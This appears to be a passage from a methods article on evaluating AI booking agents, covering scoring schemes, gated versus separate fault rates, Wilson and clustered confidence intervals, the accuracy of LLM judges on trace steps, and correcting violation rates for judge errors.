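| Method | Who or what supplies the standard | Does order matter? | What do extra questions cost? | Does one violation cancel a success? |
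|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Task writers' answer key | No | Nothing | Only a wrong result does |
| Gated procedure score | Written policy, read by an LLM judge | Where the policy says so | Nothing | Yes |
| Required questions | Facts that task writers removed | No | Nothing | One missed question does |
| Question precision | Facts that task writers removed | No | A lower score | No |
| Informed or lucky | Human reviewers | Yes | Nothing | No, it only labels the success |
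| Availability check | The evaluator's rule | Yes | Nothing | The evaluator decides |
| Statements before booking | The actual booking, compared with the agent's messages | Yes | Nothing | Yes |

The faults a method can miss depend on where its standard comes from. A written policy can omit availability, and a task writer can overlook a reasonable question. Comparing the agent's messages with the booking, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids both problems but can't show whether the booking was what the customer wanted.

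Order matters in the methods that look at what the agent knew or said when it acted. Under those methods, the choice in trace B would still be lucky if the agent asked about the nights only after it had booked.

### One gate or several rates

An evaluator who uses several of these methods has to decide whether to combine them into a single pass/fail check or report a separate rate for each fault.

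Suppose two agents each attempt 100 different bookings and reach the right final state in 90. Agent 1 tells the customer the wrong breakfast hours in 27 of those 90 runs. Agent 2 books without approval in 9 of its 90. Neither agent breaks any other rule.

| Share of all 100 bookings | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right final state | 90% | 90% |
| Right, but with wrong breakfast hours | 27% | 0% |
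| Right, but booked without approval | 0% | 9% |
| Passes a gate on every rule | 63% | 81% |
| Passes a gate on approval only | 90% | 81% |

Agent 2 ranks higher if the gate covers every rule, but agent 1 does if the gate covers only approval. Most customers would probably prefer agent 1, because an unwanted booking is much worse for them than a late breakfast. Readers can make that judgement themselves from the separate rates, but not from the 63% and 81%, which don't show what went wrong.

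Unlike a gate, separate rates don't show whether the faults occur in the same runs. If an agent skips the availability check in 10% of bookings and approval in 10%, the share of bookings free of both faults could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two methods by publishing the result of every check for every run, so readers can apply their own gate.

### An interval for 100 runs

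Suppose that an agent booked without approval in 14 of 100 runs, each on a different task. Another 100 tasks of the same type would probably give a slightly different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.14$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from 8.5% to 22.1%.

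The more familiar normal-approximation formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives 7.2% to 20.8%, but it works badly for rare faults. For 2 violations in 100 runs, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal-approximation intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

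Very small samples provide little information with either formula. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge used to evaluate a coffee-ordering agent and found that it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch. The Wilson interval for that 22% runs from 6.3% to 54.7%.

When an evaluator tests two agents or two settings on the same tasks, comparing the results task by task gives more information than comparing totals. For EgoUseBench, Chen and colleagues ran the model qwen3.5-27b on 200 tasks, once with all the footage available beforehand and once with the footage arriving during the task. The model passed 83 tasks in the first setting and 82 in the second, but the outcome changed on 53 tasks, with 27 going from pass to fail and 26 from fail to pass. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.5 to +6.5 percentage points, so the similar totals don't rule out a moderate effect in either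 direction.

### Five runs of one task are not five tasks

An evaluator could also get 100 runs by having the agent attempt 20 tasks five times each. This takes less work because there are fewer tasks to write, but it gives less information about other bookings. If the agent always asks for approval before booking a hotel and never before booking a taxi, repeating a taxi task gives no new information.

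The loss depends on how similar the runs of one task are. If each task has $m$ runs and the correlation between two runs of the same task is $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With 14 violations in 100 runs, the approximate intervals are:

| Design | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 8.5% to 22% |
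| 20 tasks, five runs each, $\rho = 0.5$ | 33 | 6% to 29% |
| 20 tasks, five runs each, $\rho = 1$ | 20 | 5% to 35% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related test items. This method estimates from the data how similar the items in each group are, so its standard errors fall between those for fully independent items and those for groups counted as single observations.

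Different tasks can be related too. AppWorld-UL groups its tasks into variants of one scenario, and an agent that doesn't notice two workout notes in one variant may well miss them in the others. In EgoUseBench, Chen and colleagues computed their intervals by drawing whole recordings at random 2,000 times. In an experiment with three runs per version of a task, they averaged the runs first. An evaluator of booking agents could do the same with whole tasks or scenarios.

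An evaluator still needs repeated runs to compute pass^k, but spending the money on more tasks gives a better estimate of how often the agent will go wrong on new requests.

### How often judges are right about a single step

All these intervals assume that the violations were counted correctly. An LLM judge often does the counting, and it makes mistakes. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for testing judges on individual steps of a trace. Two agents attempted τ-bench's shop tasks, and LLM judges decided whether each step contained an error and explained why. The judges' prompt defined a missed question to the user or a missed tool call as an error, so it covers the faults in traces B and C.

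Three experienced data scientists then checked the flagged steps in 185 shop traces, spending about 20 minutes on each trace. They decided whether the judge had found a real error and, if so, whether its explanation was right. They agreed well on a sample that all three reviewed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| Judge | Steps flagged | Real error | Real error, correctly explained |
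|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 89% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 375 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 425 | 58% | 34% |

For about a quarter of their flags, even the two better judges picked a step that did contain an error but gave a wrong or inadequate explanation. An evaluator who wants to count missing confirmations separately from other faults needs those explanations to be right. Pisupati and colleagues don't give results by type of error, so the dataset's published figures don't show how well judges spot a missing question.

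Qwen3 has the best percentages, but it correctly flagged only 182 steps, compared with 314 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on the same traces. It therefore missed at least 132 faulty steps, so its recall is at most 58%. Its exact recall is unknown because the reviewers checked only steps that a judge had flagged.

The share of flags that are right also depends on the agent being judged. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort was right about the step in 89% of its flags for one agent and 76% for the other. When an agent makes fewer errors, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms even if the judge is equally good, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model judged the second agent less well.

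A judge's error rate on steps doesn't carry over directly to whole runs. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and a run has 20 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will flag at least one step in $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, of flawless runs. To estimate the share of runs with a violation, an evaluator has to measure the judge's errors on whole runs.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

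The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of violating runs that the judge flags, which earlier sections called recall. Specificity, $c$, is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two sources of flags. If the true violation rate is $v$, the judge flags a share

$$p = s\,v + (1-c)(1-v)$$

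of all runs, where the first term is the violations it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $v$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$v = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flagged 14 of the 100 bookings, and it has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Then

$$v = \frac{0.14 + 0.95 - 1}{0.50 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.09}{0.45} = 0.20$$

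If 20 of 100 runs contain a violation, the judge correctly flags 10 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 clean runs, for a total of 14 flagged runs.

Applying the correction to both ends of the original interval also widens it, from 8.5%–22.1% to 8%–38%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is little better than guessing.

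This still treats sensitivity and specificity as known. In practice, an evaluator estimates them from human-labelled runs. If people found 20 violating runs and the judge flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 30% to 70%. With the other numbers unchanged, the corrected rate could be anything from 14% to 36%, before any allowance for having only 100 test runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for combining these uncertainties into a single interval and explains how to divide the labelling effort to make that interval shorter.

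Human annotators also miss violations. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, the defect was real and one annotator had overlooked it. A judge's sensitivity will look too high if the labels omit violations that the judge also misses.

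No formula can recover the true defect rate from a judge that flags nothing. In the batch where Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged nothing, $p$ is 0 and the corrected rate is zero or negative, although people had found defects. Correction can also fail when faults are rare. A judge with 95% specificity flags 5% of runs even if the agent never breaks a rule, so an observed rate of 4% gives a corrected rate of −2%. The evaluator can then conclude only that the true rate is probably low, and needs people or ordinary code to measure it.

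Judge errors also accumulate in a gate. If each of six judgements has a specificity of 95% and the errors are independent, a flawless run passes all six only about 74% of the time ($0.95^6$). Cao and colleagues' judge seems to have done better, since reviewers rejected few of its flags in the airline runs. For a gated score, the evaluator should have people label whole runs as clean or not, then use those labels to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of the combined verdict.
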